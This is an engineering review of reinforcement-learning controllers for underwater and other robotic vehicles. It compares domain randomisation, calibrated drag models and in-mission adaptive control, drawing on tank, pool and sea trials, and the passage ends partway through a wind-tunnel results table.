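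Training a policy to maximize average reward across simulated conditions can leave rare failures uncorrected if the reward has a lower limit. In the reward that Cai and colleagues used, no step can score below zero, so a policy that fails completely on 5% of the simulated vehicles loses at most 5% of the highest possible average. Such a policy could still fail for an operator whose only vehicle behaves like one of that 5%.

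Worst-case training has the opposite weakness, because one implausible vehicle in the set can determine the whole policy. Some methods fall between average-case and worst-case training. EPOpt, for example, trains on the worst-scoring fraction of the vehicles in each batch. Adversarial training adds a second network that learns which disturbances do the most harm. The controllers in the undersea trials described below were all trained to optimise average performance across the simulated conditions.

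### The procedure

A developer first decides what to vary. Cai and colleagues chose the vehicle's volume and the offset between its centre of buoyancy and its centre of mass, because an extra housing changes both. Developers can also vary sensor readings and their timing. *AquaOrbit* (2026), in which an underwater vehicle learned to circle a target that it sees only intermittently, describes delaying each camera reading by three to five frames and adding noise that depends on the distance to the target.

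CUREE's simulated volume was 22.75 litres. Cai's team prepared three settings, with no variation, small variation and large variation. The small setting varied the volume by about 1.5 litres and moved the centre of buoyancy within a sphere of radius 0.25 metres. The large setting doubled both figures.

During training, the simulator draws parameters for each vehicle and runs all the vehicles in parallel. The policy does not receive these values, so it must learn commands that work across their range. MarineGym, a simulator by Chu, Huang and colleagues (2025), computes 250,000 frames a second on one consumer graphics card. If each frame is one command and the vehicle receives 20 commands a second, a three-second episode takes 60 frames, and the simulator completes more than 4,000 episodes a second.

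The developer then compares the trained policies in simulation, picks one and freezes its network weights, so the vehicle runs the same function on every mission.

### Trials in tanks, pools and the sea

Fosso and colleagues varied mass, volume and the offset of the centre of buoyancy during training, then tested the policy on a BlueROV2 Heavy in an indoor pool. They ran three trials: a straight line out and back, a square with a 600-gram weight on the vehicle's left side, and a square with a random orientation at each corner, including up to 90 degrees of roll and pitch. The weight added 5% to the vehicle's mass and made it sink rather than float. The vehicle still followed the square, although it lagged behind fast changes in sideways and vertical speed. In the last trial it responded too slowly to a large dip in the commanded vertical speed, and its depth strayed slightly from the path.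 No other controller ran the same courses, so the trials cannot show whether the policy did better than a carefully tuned PID loop would have.

Tunçay, Andres and Carlucho (2025), in *Fast Policy Learning for 6-DOF Position Control of Underwater Vehicles*, compared three learned policies with model predictive control on the same model of vehicle. Model predictive control uses a mathematical model of the vehicle to plan several steps ahead and replans at every step. The researchers trained each policy with a different learning algorithm and varied only the simulated strength of gravity, as a stand-in for changes in buoyancy. In an indoor tank, each controller followed a helix while facing its centre. The policies' root-mean-square position errors were between 0.10 and 0.16 metres, compared with 0.32 for model predictive control. When someone tugged the vehicle's tether, the errors were 0.08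 to 0.19 metres for the policies and 0.23 for model predictive control.

That is the best result against a conventional controller in these trials, but Tunçay and colleagues say that better identification of the vehicle's dynamics would improve the conventional controller. A motion-capture system also supplied every controller with the vehicle's position, and an AUV at sea has no position source that accurate.

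Swim4Real, the controller that used 39% less energy than PID, was trained with much less variation. According to Fosso and colleagues, its developers varied the vehicle's mass by 0.7% and trained for 15 hours, and in the physical tests the vehicle held a constant position and orientation. Moving from fresh water to the sea changes buoyancy by 2.8%, four times the variation used in training. The energy saving is therefore good evidence for learned control, though it only weakly supports broad randomisation.

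Weng and colleagues tested their policy at Hiratsuka Port in Japan. Their AUV, the 230-kilogram Tri-TON, had to hold its position and heading relative to a small surface craft so that a beam of light from the AUV could reach the craft. In training, they randomised the starting positions, headings and target's speed, and added random noise to the measured and commanded velocities. The noise for forward motion had a standard deviation of 0.1 metres per second, half of the AUV's permitted top speed.

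In the one sea run they present, Tri-TON came within 0.34 metres of the ideal point after 17 seconds but was 3.14 metres away at 97 seconds. When the team moved the surface craft, the AUV followed and was 0.20 metres from the ideal point at 199 seconds. A later version did better, with reported sea errors within 1 metre and 10 degrees (Weng, Chun and colleagues, 2024, *Autonomous Underwater Vehicle Link Alignment Control in Unknown Environments Using Reinforcement Learning*).

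The comparison between the 2024 controller and a simple guidance rule used only simulation, with 1,000 episodes for each. The rule kept the vehicles aligned for longer, an average of 801 of 1,500 time steps compared with 758 for the controller. The controller's forward speed commands added up to less than half of the rule's, which suggests a large saving in energy. Its average angular error was slightly smaller, and its position error slightly larger.

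### Whether randomisation made the difference

The in-water trials on CUREE, the BlueROV2 and Tri-TON tested only policies trained with randomisation, so their success could be due as much to adequate physics, a well-chosen reward or ordinary feedback as to the variation in training.

Zhang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *FinsSim*, ran the comparison that those trials lack. Their vehicle, FinsROV, has eight thrusters and operated in a pool under an overhead camera. They calibrated the simulator with measurements of the vehicle, then trained policies with and without randomisation. The vehicle followed four paths, with these root-mean-square horizontal errors in metres:

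| Path | With randomisation | Without randomisation | PID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0.068 | 0.135 | 0.182 |
| Broken line | 0.086 | 0.136 | 0.196 |
| Ellipse | 0.091 | 0.166 | 0.174 |
| Figure of eight | 0.051 | 0.163 | 0.207 |

Randomisation reduced the error by 37% to 69%, but it did not help the vehicle hold still. To pass the holding test, the vehicle had to stay within 10 centimetres and 10 degrees of a target for ten seconds. It succeeded at seven of eight targets with either policy. With the randomised policy, it took a median of 37 seconds to settle, compared with 20 seconds without randomisation, and its position error was slightly larger.

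The table reports results from one training seed, the number that fixes the random choices made during training. Zhang and colleagues say they tried others and found that the effect of randomisation depended on the seed as well as the task, so the size of the gain on these paths is uncertain. The PID figures also call for caution, because the controller's heading error of 44 degrees in the holding test suggests poor tuning.

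Randomisation was less helpful for one ground vehicle. *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026) reports that randomising the strength of the actuators' response had no clear benefit. Policies performed about equally well with and without it in simulation, and it did not improve success on real trails.

### The cost of wide ranges

If some variation helps, a developer might be tempted to vary everything widely. The heading example shows what this can cost. Suppose that training minimises the average squared error after one step. The best fraction of the heading error to command is then

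k = (average of g) ÷ (average of g²)

If g is spread evenly between 0.8 and 1.2 in training, k is 0.99. If it is spread evenly between 0.2 and 1.8, k is 0.82. On an ordinary vehicle, for which g is 1, the policy trained on the narrow range leaves about 1% of the error, and the one trained on the wide range leaves about 18%. Training on the wide range protects against strong responses but slows correction on the vehicle the operator most probably has.

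Cai and colleagues looked for this effect in simulation. They moved the centre of buoyancy forward and removed 1.5 litres of volume, changes roughly at the limit of their small randomisation setting. The mean squared position error was 0.108 without randomisation, 0.081 with the small setting and 0.104 with the large one. Each setting roughly halved the orientation error. They suggest that the policy learns behaviour that is right on average, which becomes too conservative when the range is wide, and they chose the small setting for the tank. Their results only partly fit that explanation, because the large setting had the lowest position error on the unaltered vehicle. They trained only one network per setting, so chance in training could also account for some of the differences.

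Data from a walking humanoid robot support training with intermediate ranges of simulated conditions. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) compares three sets of ranges. The error in forward speed was 0.35 metres per second with narrow ranges, 0.27 with wide ones and 0.20 with an intermediate set that the developers had adjusted for the robot. The errors in sideways speed and turning hardly differed between the three sets.

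Averaging also explains why randomisation cannot remove the steady errors seen on CUREE. Training might cover vehicles that need 7 newtons of upward thrust, 7 newtons of downward thrust or no thrust to stay at the target depth. When they are at rest on the target, they all produce the same observation, so a policy that receives only the present state has to give them all the same command. The natural compromise is no thrust, which causes the light and heavy vehicles to settle off target.

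Fosso and colleagues added six running totals of past speed and orientation errors to the policy's inputs. A heavy vehicle builds up different totals from a light one, so the policy can respond differently to each. In their straight-line trial, the speeds and heading settled on the commanded values. Policies that use a longer record of recent motion extend this idea by adapting during the mission.

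Wide ranges also spread training thinly. *Physical AI* (2026) warns that a range is of little use if it contains the true value but the distribution places almost no probability near it. The average objective makes this precise. For each simulated vehicle, define the shortfall as the gap between the policy's value and the best value that any policy could reach on that vehicle. No shortfall is negative. If the average shortfall is δ, then vehicles that make up a share q of the draws can have an average shortfall as large as

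δ ÷ q

If δ is 2 points out of 100, a group that makes up 10% of the draws may lose up to 20 points, and a group that makes up 2% may lose all 100.

The share of simulated vehicles that are close to the real one also shrinks quickly as the number of parameters grows. A simulated vehicle can be counted as close if each of its parameters is within a tenth of the range's width of the true value. If the draws are uniform and independent, and the true values are away from the edges of their ranges, one vehicle in five is close when there is one parameter, one in 125 when there are three, and about one in 390,000 when there are eight. A policy does not need to train on a close match, since it may interpolate between more distant vehicles, but the average score no longer gives any assurance about the real vehicle. For this reason, *Physical AI* recommends reporting results for separate groups of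 conditions as well as the average.

Theory offers little further assurance for steering, because thruster commands vary continuously. *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* (2026) notes that all the bounds its authors know of on the sim-to-real gap under randomisation assume a finite set of possible actions or something stronger.

### Parameters left out

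Randomisation directly prepares a policy only for the changes that the developer includes. In the gravity experiment, the BlueROV2 settled on target when Tunçay and colleagues commanded a roll of 0.6 radians (about 34 degrees), but a small error remained when they commanded the same angle in pitch. Their simulation varied the amount of buoyancy but placed the centre of buoyancy exactly at the centre of gravity. On the real vehicle, a slight misalignment probably produced a twisting force that was absent from training, although they had not yet tested this explanation.

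Two of the other simulators did not model delay. Weng and colleagues attributed Tri-TON's largest deviation mainly to the vehicle's inertia and slow thrusters, and planned to add thruster delay to the simulation. Cai and colleagues, who left out motor delay, had to smooth large jumps in the target orientation to keep CUREE stable. They also found that bulky housings obstructed some thrusters more than others. Varying the volume during training could not prepare the policy for this imbalance.

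A simulator can also vary a disturbance in the wrong form. The training noise for Tri-TON's 2024 controller pushed the simulated AUV in a new random direction every 0.2 seconds, so the pushes largely cancelled out. With a standard deviation of 0.1 metres per second, they would typically move a vehicle that made no corrections about 0.35 metres along one axis in a minute, whereas a steady current of 0.1 metres per second would carry it 6 metres. Feedback seems to have compensated for the difference, because Weng and colleagues still recorded errors within 1 metre and 10 degrees in a simulated test with currents of about that strength. Training can therefore protect a controller somewhat beyond the range of conditions it covered, but developers can find out how far only by testing.

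Errors in a simulator's equations are harder to cover, because changing the parameters cannot correct them. With a simplified drag model, FinsROV could not hold any of its eight targets, with or without randomisation.

### Choosing ranges from data or in stages

Defenders of randomisation reply that badly chosen ranges cause these problems. One remedy is automatic domain randomisation, which starts training with little variation and widens each range whenever the policy meets a performance target within the current one. The policy learns to handle easy conditions first, and the developer does not have to guess the final width. The method's best-known success is a robot hand that OpenAI trained in 2019 to manipulate a Rubik's Cube.

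The accounts of the tank, pool and sea trials above mention no automatic widening, but *AquaOrbit* applies a simpler version to lost camera images. Over 500 training iterations, the simulator steadily makes the blackouts more frequent and longer, up to 280 frames. The vehicle learns to hold its course and find the target again after short interruptions before it meets long ones. The increase follows a fixed schedule that does not depend on the policy's success.

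Another remedy is to fit the ranges to measurements. Lu, Cheng and Hu (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Underwater Vehicles*, used data to inform the randomisation, tested the resulting controllers in a laboratory tank, and reported successful transfer to AUVs with different dynamics. *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* describes a general form of this approach, in which recorded data from the real system are used to concentrate the distribution on plausible physics while keeping some variation. It notes that earlier work had not established whether the fitted distribution approaches the true dynamics as data accumulate, or how much it narrows the sim-to-real gap compared with uniform ranges.

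Measurement also helps a developer decide what to vary in simulation. *Sim-to-Real RL for ASVs using SysID* (2026), which concerns autonomous surface vessels, recommends reserving heavy randomisation for unknown disturbances such as wind and water, rather than applying it to measured quantities. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) adds that randomised values should preserve the relationships between parameters. If a simulator varies mass and volume independently, for example, it will produce vehicles that float or sink too strongly to be used in practice, and the policy will lose precision by learning to control them.

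Fitted ranges are only as broad as the data behind them, so measurements from a calm tank with one payload will produce a narrow distribution around those conditions. A developer who expects the vehicle to enter a river mouth or carry a new sonar housing still has to widen the range by judgement and accept some loss of precision.

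## The view that the simulator's physics must be right first

Randomisation cannot supply a force that the simulator's equations omit. Suppose an operator bolts a camera housing to the left side of an AUV. The housing's drag makes the vehicle veer left whenever it drives forward. In a simulator that treats each axis of motion separately, the water exerts no turning force on a vehicle that drives straight, whatever the drag coefficients. A policy could train there on any number of random draws without being exposed to this veer.

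Engineers who hold this view improve the model first and randomise only what they cannot measure. Legged robots offer a well-known precedent. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* recounts that in 2018 Tan and colleagues found that randomised dynamics alone were not enough to transfer a walking policy from simulation to a four-legged robot. The transfer worked after they improved the model of the robot's motors and randomised the remaining uncertainty. In 2019 Hwangbo and colleagues replaced the motor equations for another four-legged robot with a learned network, and policies trained in that simulator worked on the robot without further training. Under water, drag is a large source of error.

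### The forces on an underwater vehicle

Many marine simulators use a model of vehicle motion by Thor Fossen, a Norwegian control engineer. The documentation of Gazebo, an open-source robot simulator, gives it in this form:

Ma + C(v)v + D(v)v = F

The vector v contains the vehicle's speeds along three axes and its turning rates about them, and a contains the matching accelerations. F contains the forces and torques from the thrusters, weight and buoyancy. M is the inertia, D(v)v is the drag, and C(v)v accounts for the axes turning with the vehicle. In a current, v is the velocity relative to the moving water.

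The inertia includes added mass, which for a sphere equals half the mass of the displaced water. A long hull moves little water when it speeds up along its length and a great deal when it speeds up sideways. A sample configuration in Gazebo's documentation has an added mass of 4.9 kilograms lengthways and 126.3 kilograms across. This difference links the axes even at constant speed. If such a vehicle moves forward at 1 metre per second while slipping sideways at 0.1, the water twists it with a torque of

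(126.3 − 4.9) × 1 × 0.1 ≈ 12 newton-metres

which tends to turn it broadside to its direction of travel.

Drag also links the axes, because it depends on the total speed. If a roundish vehicle whose drag is c times the square of its speed moves diagonally, at 0.5 metres per second forward and 0.5 sideways, its total speed is 0.71 metres per second. The forward part of the drag is then 0.71 × 0.5 × c, or 0.35c. A model that treats each axis separately gives 0.5² × c, or 0.25c, which is 29% too low. Raising c by 41% corrects the diagonal case but makes the drag 41% too high when the vehicle drives straight. Randomising c therefore never produces a simulated vehicle that is right in both cases. Fins, frames and housings also deflect water, so forward motion can push the vehicle sideways or twist it.

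Weight acts at the centre of mass and buoyancy at the centre of the displaced volume. When the centre of buoyancy is higher by a distance h, the two forces right a tilted vehicle with a torque of

mass × 9.81 × h × sin(tilt)

The simulated vehicle in *CORL-AUV* has a mass of 25.9 kilograms and an h of 1 centimetre, so this torque never exceeds 2.5 newton-metres, and a small shift in balance can overcome it.

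Thrusters respond late, and their force depends on the vehicle's motion. *Sim-to-Real RL for ASVs using SysID* describes a simulator for the BlueBoat, a small surface vessel with two propellers, in which thrust covers a share of

1 − e^(−t/0.15)

of a commanded change after t seconds. A policy that issues 20 commands a second would get only 28% of the change before its next command. In the version fitted to the real vessel, a propeller also loses about a third of its thrust at 0.5 metres per second, and it delivers only 54% as much force in reverse.

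### Three models of drag

Software can calculate added mass from a hull's shape. According to Gazebo's documentation, drag coefficients generally require experiments, though developers who cannot run any may estimate the coefficients from a similar vehicle. The *CORL-AUV* team, which includes two researchers behind the earlier CUREE policy, tested whether the choice of drag model affects how a policy performs on a real vehicle. They trained policies in the same way with each of three drag models.

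The simplest is the box of equivalent inertia, which Cai and colleagues had used for CUREE. It replaces the vehicle with a solid box that has the same mass and the same resistance to rotation. The main drag force along the x axis is

2ρ × ry × rz × |vx| × vx

where ρ is the density of water and ry and rz are half the box's width and height. This is the standard drag formula with a coefficient of 1. The model also has a term for viscosity, but for a box 40 centimetres on a side at 0.5 metres per second that term gives 0.0025 newtons, compared with 20 for the main one.

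MuJoCo's simpler fluid model represents the vehicle as a box. The box is quick to compute and needs no trials, but its size depends on where the vehicle's mass lies, so a heavy battery in the middle shrinks it even though water still flows around the whole hull. The model also treats each axis separately and omits added mass. *Fluid forces*, the MuJoCo page that defines the model, states that proper fluid simulation is beyond the physics engine's scope. It also describes a more elaborate model, based on an ellipsoid, that includes added mass.

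For the next model, the team used system identification. They drove the real vehicle along one axis, cut the thrusters and recorded how it slowed, which is called a coast-down run. They assumed that drag is proportional to speed, so that

m × (rate of change of v) = −d × v

where m is the effective mass and d the drag coefficient. The speed then falls by the same fraction every second. If a vehicle with an effective mass of 40 kilograms loses half its speed in 3 seconds, d is 40 × 0.693 ÷ 3, or about 9.2 newtons per metre per second. The team fitted the coefficients to 60 runs in straight lines and 29 in rotation.

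This model uses real measurements, but its fitted line underestimates drag at higher speeds because a coasting vehicle gives mostly slow-speed data. The model also treats each axis separately, because the team found it hard to set the real vehicle moving along several axes at once in a repeatable way.

The most detailed model came from computational fluid dynamics (CFD), which divides the water around a digital hull into small cells and solves the flow equations across them. The team computed the steady force and torque at randomly chosen velocities. One case took about 100 seconds, and 10,000 cases took two days on 48 processors. Covering every combination of straight-line motion and rotation at the same density would take 100 million cases, or about 55 years at that rate.

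They therefore computed translation and rotation separately, fitting one neural network to about 183,000 examples of translation and another to about 90,000 examples of rotation. These networks are called surrogates because they stand in for a slow calculation. During training, the simulator adds their outputs, which is about 700,000 times faster than solving the flow at every step. The surrogates keep the links between forward, sideways and vertical motion, and those between roll, pitch and yaw. They miss some effects that arise when the vehicle moves and turns at once, and steady flow does not include the added-mass force that resists acceleration.

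The team then compared all three models with 9,125 new CFD cases that combined motion and rotation:

| Drag model | Mean force error (N) | Mean force error, lower 75% of velocity range (N) | Mean torque error (N m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFD surrogates | 8.3 | 4.6 | 0.90 |
| Box | 18.5 | 10.4 | 2.17 |
| Coast-down | 27.2 | 13.9 | 2.15 |

The table compares each model with CFD, which favours the surrogates because they learned from the same software. If the CFD overstated the real drag, the coast-down model would score badly even if it were accurate. An independent check would need measured forces, for example from towing the vehicle through a tank. The policies' performance in the water is better evidence than the table.

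### CORL-AUV in the bay and the tank

The field trials took place in a calm part of Lameshur Bay in the US Virgin Islands. The vehicle had to follow three sides of a square, each 4 metres long, turning 90 degrees clockwise before each side. It received its next waypoint when it came within half a metre of the current one. Every policy had trained with slight randomisation of volume and balance. Each made five runs, which gave 15 segments per drag model.

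The surrogate policy had a 19% lower median tracking error than the box policy, finished segments 11% faster and used 31% less control effort. Roche, in *CORAL-AUV*, a project page at MIT, calls the last figure an energy saving. The paper, however, measured the sum of the squared thruster commands over time, which should rise and fall with energy use but does not measure it directly. The team also noticed that a small current, running almost parallel to two sides of the pattern, biased the measurements.

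The tank trials were more demanding, with sides 1.7 metres long and a requirement that the vehicle come within 20 centimetres and 25 degrees of the target at each corner. The team first trained policies with three sets of reward weights, from cautious to aggressive, to see how much each drag model's results depended on the choice of weights. With the cautious weights, policies often reached the right position slowly but failed to turn to the right heading. The performance of the box policies varied widely between the three sets, the coast-down policies were mediocre in all of them, and the surrogate policies reached the most waypoints overall. Developers can rarely test many reward functions on hardware, so a simulator that produces good policies even with imperfect weights saves trials.

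The team then took the best weights for each drag model and retrained them with wider randomisation. In simulation, this cut the box policy's reward by nearly half, while the surrogate and coast-down policies scored about as well as before, so the team expected the coast-down policy to work on the vehicle. With 0.907 kilograms of extra mass fixed to the vehicle's stern, the surrogate policy reached all 15 waypoints, though more slowly and with more thrust than before, but the coast-down and box policies reached none.

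This is the clearest case in undersea control of randomisation failing to make up for a poor model, but the count of 15 makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The vehicle had to complete each corner before starting the next, so a policy that could not manage one corner scored nothing for the rest of that run. The result amounts to five successful runs with one drag model and five failed runs with each of the others, all in one tank and with one trained policy per model. Training again in the same simulator might have produced a better or worse policy.

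The range of randomisation may also have been too narrow. The team varied the volume by 2%, which changes buoyancy by the equivalent of 0.52 kilograms. If the extra mass was steel or lead, it weighed about 0.8 kilograms in water, so the training would have covered only about two thirds of the change unless the vehicle started out slightly buoyant. The range for balance was wide by comparison, because it let the centre of buoyancy move by 2 centimetres, and a shift of that size towards the bow or stern would tilt an unpowered vehicle by about 63 degrees. All three policies trained with the same ranges, so the comparison between drag models is still fair, but the two failures might not have happened with a range that covered the whole change.

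It is also unclear which feature of the surrogates helped. The team suspects the links between axes, which the other two models lack. However, the coast-down model also assumed that drag rises linearly with speed, and the box took its dimensions from the vehicle's inertia instead of its hull. A direct test would be to repeat the trial with only the cross-axis terms removed from the surrogates. Fitting a curved drag law to the coast-down data would also help, since most marine simulators include one.

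### FinsSim and the value of calibration

The main supporting evidence comes from FinsSim, the simulator that Zhang and colleagues used for FinsROV. They identified the vehicle's dynamics from trials in a pool, with a fuller formula than the one in *CORL-AUV*. For forward, sideways, vertical and turning motion they fitted

force = m × (rate of change of v) + d1 × v + d2 × |v| × v + b

where m is the effective mass, which includes added mass, d1 and d2 are the straight-line and squared drag coefficients, and b is a constant force such as leftover buoyancy. In place of a plain coast-down, they applied sudden thrusts along one axis at a time. For vertical motion they drove the vehicle down and let it float back up. For roll and pitch they added the righting torque. They also measured each thruster's force in still water, separately for forward and reverse, and modelled its delay.

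Calibration requires accurate positions, but refraction at the water's surface distorts an overhead camera's image. Correcting for refraction reduced the typical horizontal error from 5.7 to 0.7 centimetres. The positioning equipment cost about 100 US dollars, compared with about 9,000 for a commercial acoustic kit for a comparable vehicle.

The researchers replayed recorded thruster commands in three versions of the simulator and compared the simulated motion with the real motion. The calibrated version had a normalised error of 0.315, compared with 1.104 for a version that adds up drag over a three-dimensional mesh of the hull and 1.374 for a simplified version without added mass. The replayed movements were along single axes, like those in the calibration trials, so the test provides little evidence about combined motion.

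The researchers then trained policies in each version and had the vehicle hold eight targets in the pool. They also removed or degraded other parts of the system one at a time. The calibrated policy in the first row trained without randomisation:

| Set-up | Position error (m) | Heading error (degrees) | Targets held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated model | 0.077 | 6.5 | 7 of 8 |
| Thruster delay left out of training | 0.055 | 3.8 | 6 of 8 |
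| Position filter bypassed | 0.069 | 13.5 | 7 of 8 |
| Noise added to position and heading | 0.658 | 13.5 | 2 of 8 |
| Mesh model | 0.746 | 12.2 | 0 of 8 |
| Mesh model with randomisation | 0.197 | 8.6 | 0 of 8 |
| Simplified model | 0.598 | 23.4 | 0 of 8 |
| Simplified model with randomisation | 0.609 | 5.5 | 0 of 8 |

The choice of fluid model determined whether the vehicle could hold a target. Randomisation reduced the mesh policy's position error by almost three quarters, but the vehicle still could not stay within 10 centimetres. It did not reduce the simplified model's position error, most of which was in depth. If the vehicle sat steadily at the wrong depth, drag and added mass cannot be the cause, because neither acts on a vehicle at rest in still water. The calibrated model's constant force or its better thrust data may have mattered more for depth than its treatment of moving water.

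Leaving out thruster delay lowered both errors but also reduced the target count by one, a result Zhang and colleagues call inconclusive. Good position data mattered about as much as good physics, since noise of 5 centimetres and 10 degrees in the readings reduced the count from seven targets to two.

FinsSim and *CORL-AUV* seem to conflict on whether a simulator's model should be fitted to measurements of the real vehicle or built from the hull's geometry. The fitted model did better in FinsSim's pool tests, while the geometric model did better in *CORL-AUV*'s tank tests. The details of the models probably explain the difference. Zhang and colleagues measured a nonlinear drag law, and their geometric model was a mesh with adjustable coefficients. The *CORL-AUV* team measured only a linear drag law, and they computed the flow around the hull for their geometric model. Neither approach is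 reliably better, so a developer has to check any model against the vehicle's recorded motion.

### Measuring and randomising compared

Time on a real vehicle is scarce, and developers can spend it on measurement or rely on wider randomisation. *How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget Be Spent?* (Rizvi and Tomar, 2026) compared the two approaches on a simulated pendulum. A simulator with a mass of 2.0 and a length of 1.5, both hidden from the learner, stood in for the real system. The learner started with a guess of 1.0 for each. Scores were negative, and closer to zero was better.

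With no measurements, the average score was −771. Ten trial runs on the hidden system raised it to −344, and further runs improved it little. A policy trained without measurements, over a range wide enough to include the true values, scored only −749. Once the learner had any data, the policy did best when it trained on the estimated values alone, and varying them by 50% lowered the score by 165 to 198 points.

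These results favour measurement, but the pendulum's equations were exactly right and only two numbers were unknown. Rizvi and Tomar limit their conclusion to such cases. They expect randomisation to help more when the equations are wrong, because measurement cannot then make the simulator match reality. They cite Valassakis and colleagues, who found that random pushes during training competed well with more complex methods when the model was wrong. Random pushes, unlike random coefficients, can imitate a force the equations leave out. FinsSim's mesh policy partly fits this account, because randomisation helped it a great deal but did not make it good enough.

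The BlueBoat experiments in *Sim-to-Real RL for ASVs using SysID* show a way to measure a vessel's parameters when the simulator's equations are known to be imperfect. The researchers first calculated drag and thrust coefficients from a few recorded manoeuvres in open water. They then replayed the recorded commands in the simulator, and a search algorithm adjusted nine parameters, each by up to 30%, until the simulated boat followed the recorded tracks. They wanted the simulator to behave like the vessel, even if some of its parameters were physically wrong.

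In a river with varying currents, the second step reduced the average position error while holding station from 1.07 metres to 0.39. It made almost no difference to path following, where the error was 0.42 metres both before and after. Wider randomisation around the adjusted values increased the error to 0.64 metres for holding station and 0.55 for path following. A policy from a simulator fitted to a single zigzag manoeuvre missed a turn and had an average error of 2.9 metres on the path. Each policy had only three or four runs per task.

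Five of the nine fitted values, covering sideways drag, turning drag and turning inertia, ended almost exactly at the 30% limit. The search would probably have moved them further without that limit, which suggests that these parameters were compensating for errors elsewhere in the model. Such a fit may work well for manoeuvres like the recorded ones but poorly for others.

### Cost and changes to the vehicle

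Defenders of randomisation reply that detailed models are expensive and apply to only one vehicle. Cai and colleagues estimated CUREE's inertia with only a ruler and a scale, and their policy still coped with an unmeasured payload. More detail also does not always help. Rizvi and Tomar cite work by Truong and colleagues in which a less faithful simulator gave better results for robot navigation.

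*CORL-AUV* answers that its surrogates let a developer train a new controller in 15 minutes or less. That is about as fast as CUREE's training, but it excludes the time taken by the fluid simulations used to build the surrogates. At the paper's stated rate of 10,000 cases in two days, simulating 273,000 examples separately would take about eight weeks on 48 processors, though a single run may have supplied several examples. That much computing time is tolerable for a navy that operates many identical vehicles, but much harder to justify for a research group that rebuilds its vehicle between cruises.

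The payload trial does not show whether the surrogates can cope with such rebuilding. A compact weight on the stern changes mass and balance but probably barely affects the flow, so the drag model remained roughly valid. A large sonar housing would also change the drag, and the team would have to run new simulations or hope that randomisation covered the difference.

One possible remedy is a surrogate that takes the vehicle's shape as an input. Waheed, Gallantree and Hasnain (2026), in *Geometry-Aware Surrogate for Real-Time Hydrodynamics Estimation of Autonomous Ground Vehicles*, built one for ground vehicles that wade through shallow water, with funding from the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. Their network predicts the force on each part of the body from its shape, its depth in the water and the flow around it. They trained it on fluid simulations of two wheeled robots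 of different sizes, choosing 175 combinations of speed, depth, flow direction and fluid density to limit the computation needed. On simulations held back from training, its typical error was 13% for the lengthways force and 3% to 12% for the vertical force. Each prediction took less than a millisecond.

Waheed and colleagues also drove a full-scale vehicle through water at several depths and fed its recorded motion to the network. The predicted drag rose with the square of speed and the predicted buoyancy rose in proportion to depth, as physics requires. This check could expose a grossly wrong model, but it did not compare the predictions with measured forces, so a network whose forces were all 30% too high would have passed. The network was also trained on only two shapes, which is few for a method meant to handle new ones.

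Identification from recorded motion takes less computation than fluid simulation and describes the vehicle as it is that day, including its housings. The BlueBoat team needed only a handful of short manoeuvres, and an AUV crew could perform similar ones at the start of a dive. But a rope caught in a thruster or a sample picked up from the seabed would make the model wrong during the mission, and the frozen policy trained on it could not adapt.

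## The view that the controller should adapt during the mission

Advocates of adaptation want the controller itself to identify changes during a dive, such as a rope caught in a thruster, by comparing the commanded motion with the actual motion.

Advocates of adaptation argue that designers cannot foresee every condition a vehicle will meet. DARPA's *LINC*, the US defence research agency's page on its Learning Introspective Control programme, makes this case for military systems. Designers model the conditions they expect, and the design can fail when damage, an unforeseen condition or an unplanned use takes the vehicle outside them. Military systems stay in service for a long time, and modifying one through procurement takes months or years, during which the operator has to cope. Randomisation does not fully solve the problem of foresight, because somebody still has to choose what to vary.

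Adaptive control is much older than deep learning. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (Annaswamy, 2021) covers seven decades of it. Current controllers adapt in two ways. Explicit adaptation continuously estimates the unknown force and corrects for it. Implicit adaptation leaves the policy's weights fixed but gives the policy a record of recent motion from which it can infer the conditions.

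### Updating a few coefficients

The integral term in a PID controller is a simple kind of explicit adaptation, since it builds up thrust until a steady error disappears. But it does not model how the unknown force depends on the vehicle's motion. Suppose a trailing rope adds drag of 8v² newtons at a speed of v metres per second. At 0.5 metres per second, the integral term gradually builds up the 2 newtons needed to cancel the extra drag. If the vehicle then speeds up to 1 metre per second, the extra drag rises to 8 newtons, and the term has to build up another 6. A controller that models the force as a × v², and has already found that a is 8, supplies all 8 newtons at once.

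Here v² is a feature and a is its coefficient. Most disturbances need several features, and engineers often cannot write them down. Neural-Fly, a drone controller from the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), uses a neural network to learn them. O'Connell, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Neural-Fly Enables Rapid Learning for Agile Flight in Strong Winds*, model the unknown force as

f ≈ φ(q, q̇) a(w)

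where q is the drone's position, q̇ its velocity and w the wind. The network φ turns the drone's motion into features that apply in any wind. The coefficients a describe the present wind, and only they change during flight.

The researchers trained the network φ on 12 minutes of flight, two minutes in each of six steady winds of up to 6.1 metres per second. A drone leans into the wind, so φ could have learned to infer the wind speed from the angle of lean, which would fail when the drone leaned for another reason. To prevent this, the researchers added a second network that tried to identify the wind from φ's features, and penalised φ whenever the second network succeeded.

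In flight, the software calculates the unexplained force y from the drone's acceleration. It then updates its estimate of the coefficients, â, by the rule

dâ/dt = −λâ − Pφᵀ R⁻¹(φâ − y) + Pφᵀ s

The first term pulls the coefficients gently towards zero, so that old estimates fade. The second changes the coefficients in whichever direction brings the predicted force, φâ, closer to y. The third adjusts them in response to s, which combines the errors in position and velocity. R reflects the expected noise in y, and P sets how fast each coefficient changes. The software recalculates P continually, much as a Kalman filter does, so that uncertain coefficients change faster. The controller then subtracts the predicted force from its command.

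With the rope, φ is v², or 0.25 at 0.5 metres per second. At that speed, if P/R stays at 20 and only the second term acts, the gap between the estimate and the true value shrinks by 71% in one second. At 1 metre per second, the gap almost disappears in a quarter of a second. When the vehicle is stationary, φ is zero and the estimate does not change.

O'Connell and colleagues tested several controllers by flying a figure of eight in a wind tunnel. The table gives the mean position error in centimetres. The "direct estimate" uses the same update rule but estimates the force itself, without learned features.

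| Wind (m/s) | Integral term | Direct estimate | Features learned on another drone | Features learned on this drone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.8 | 5.0 | 3.4 | 2.9 |
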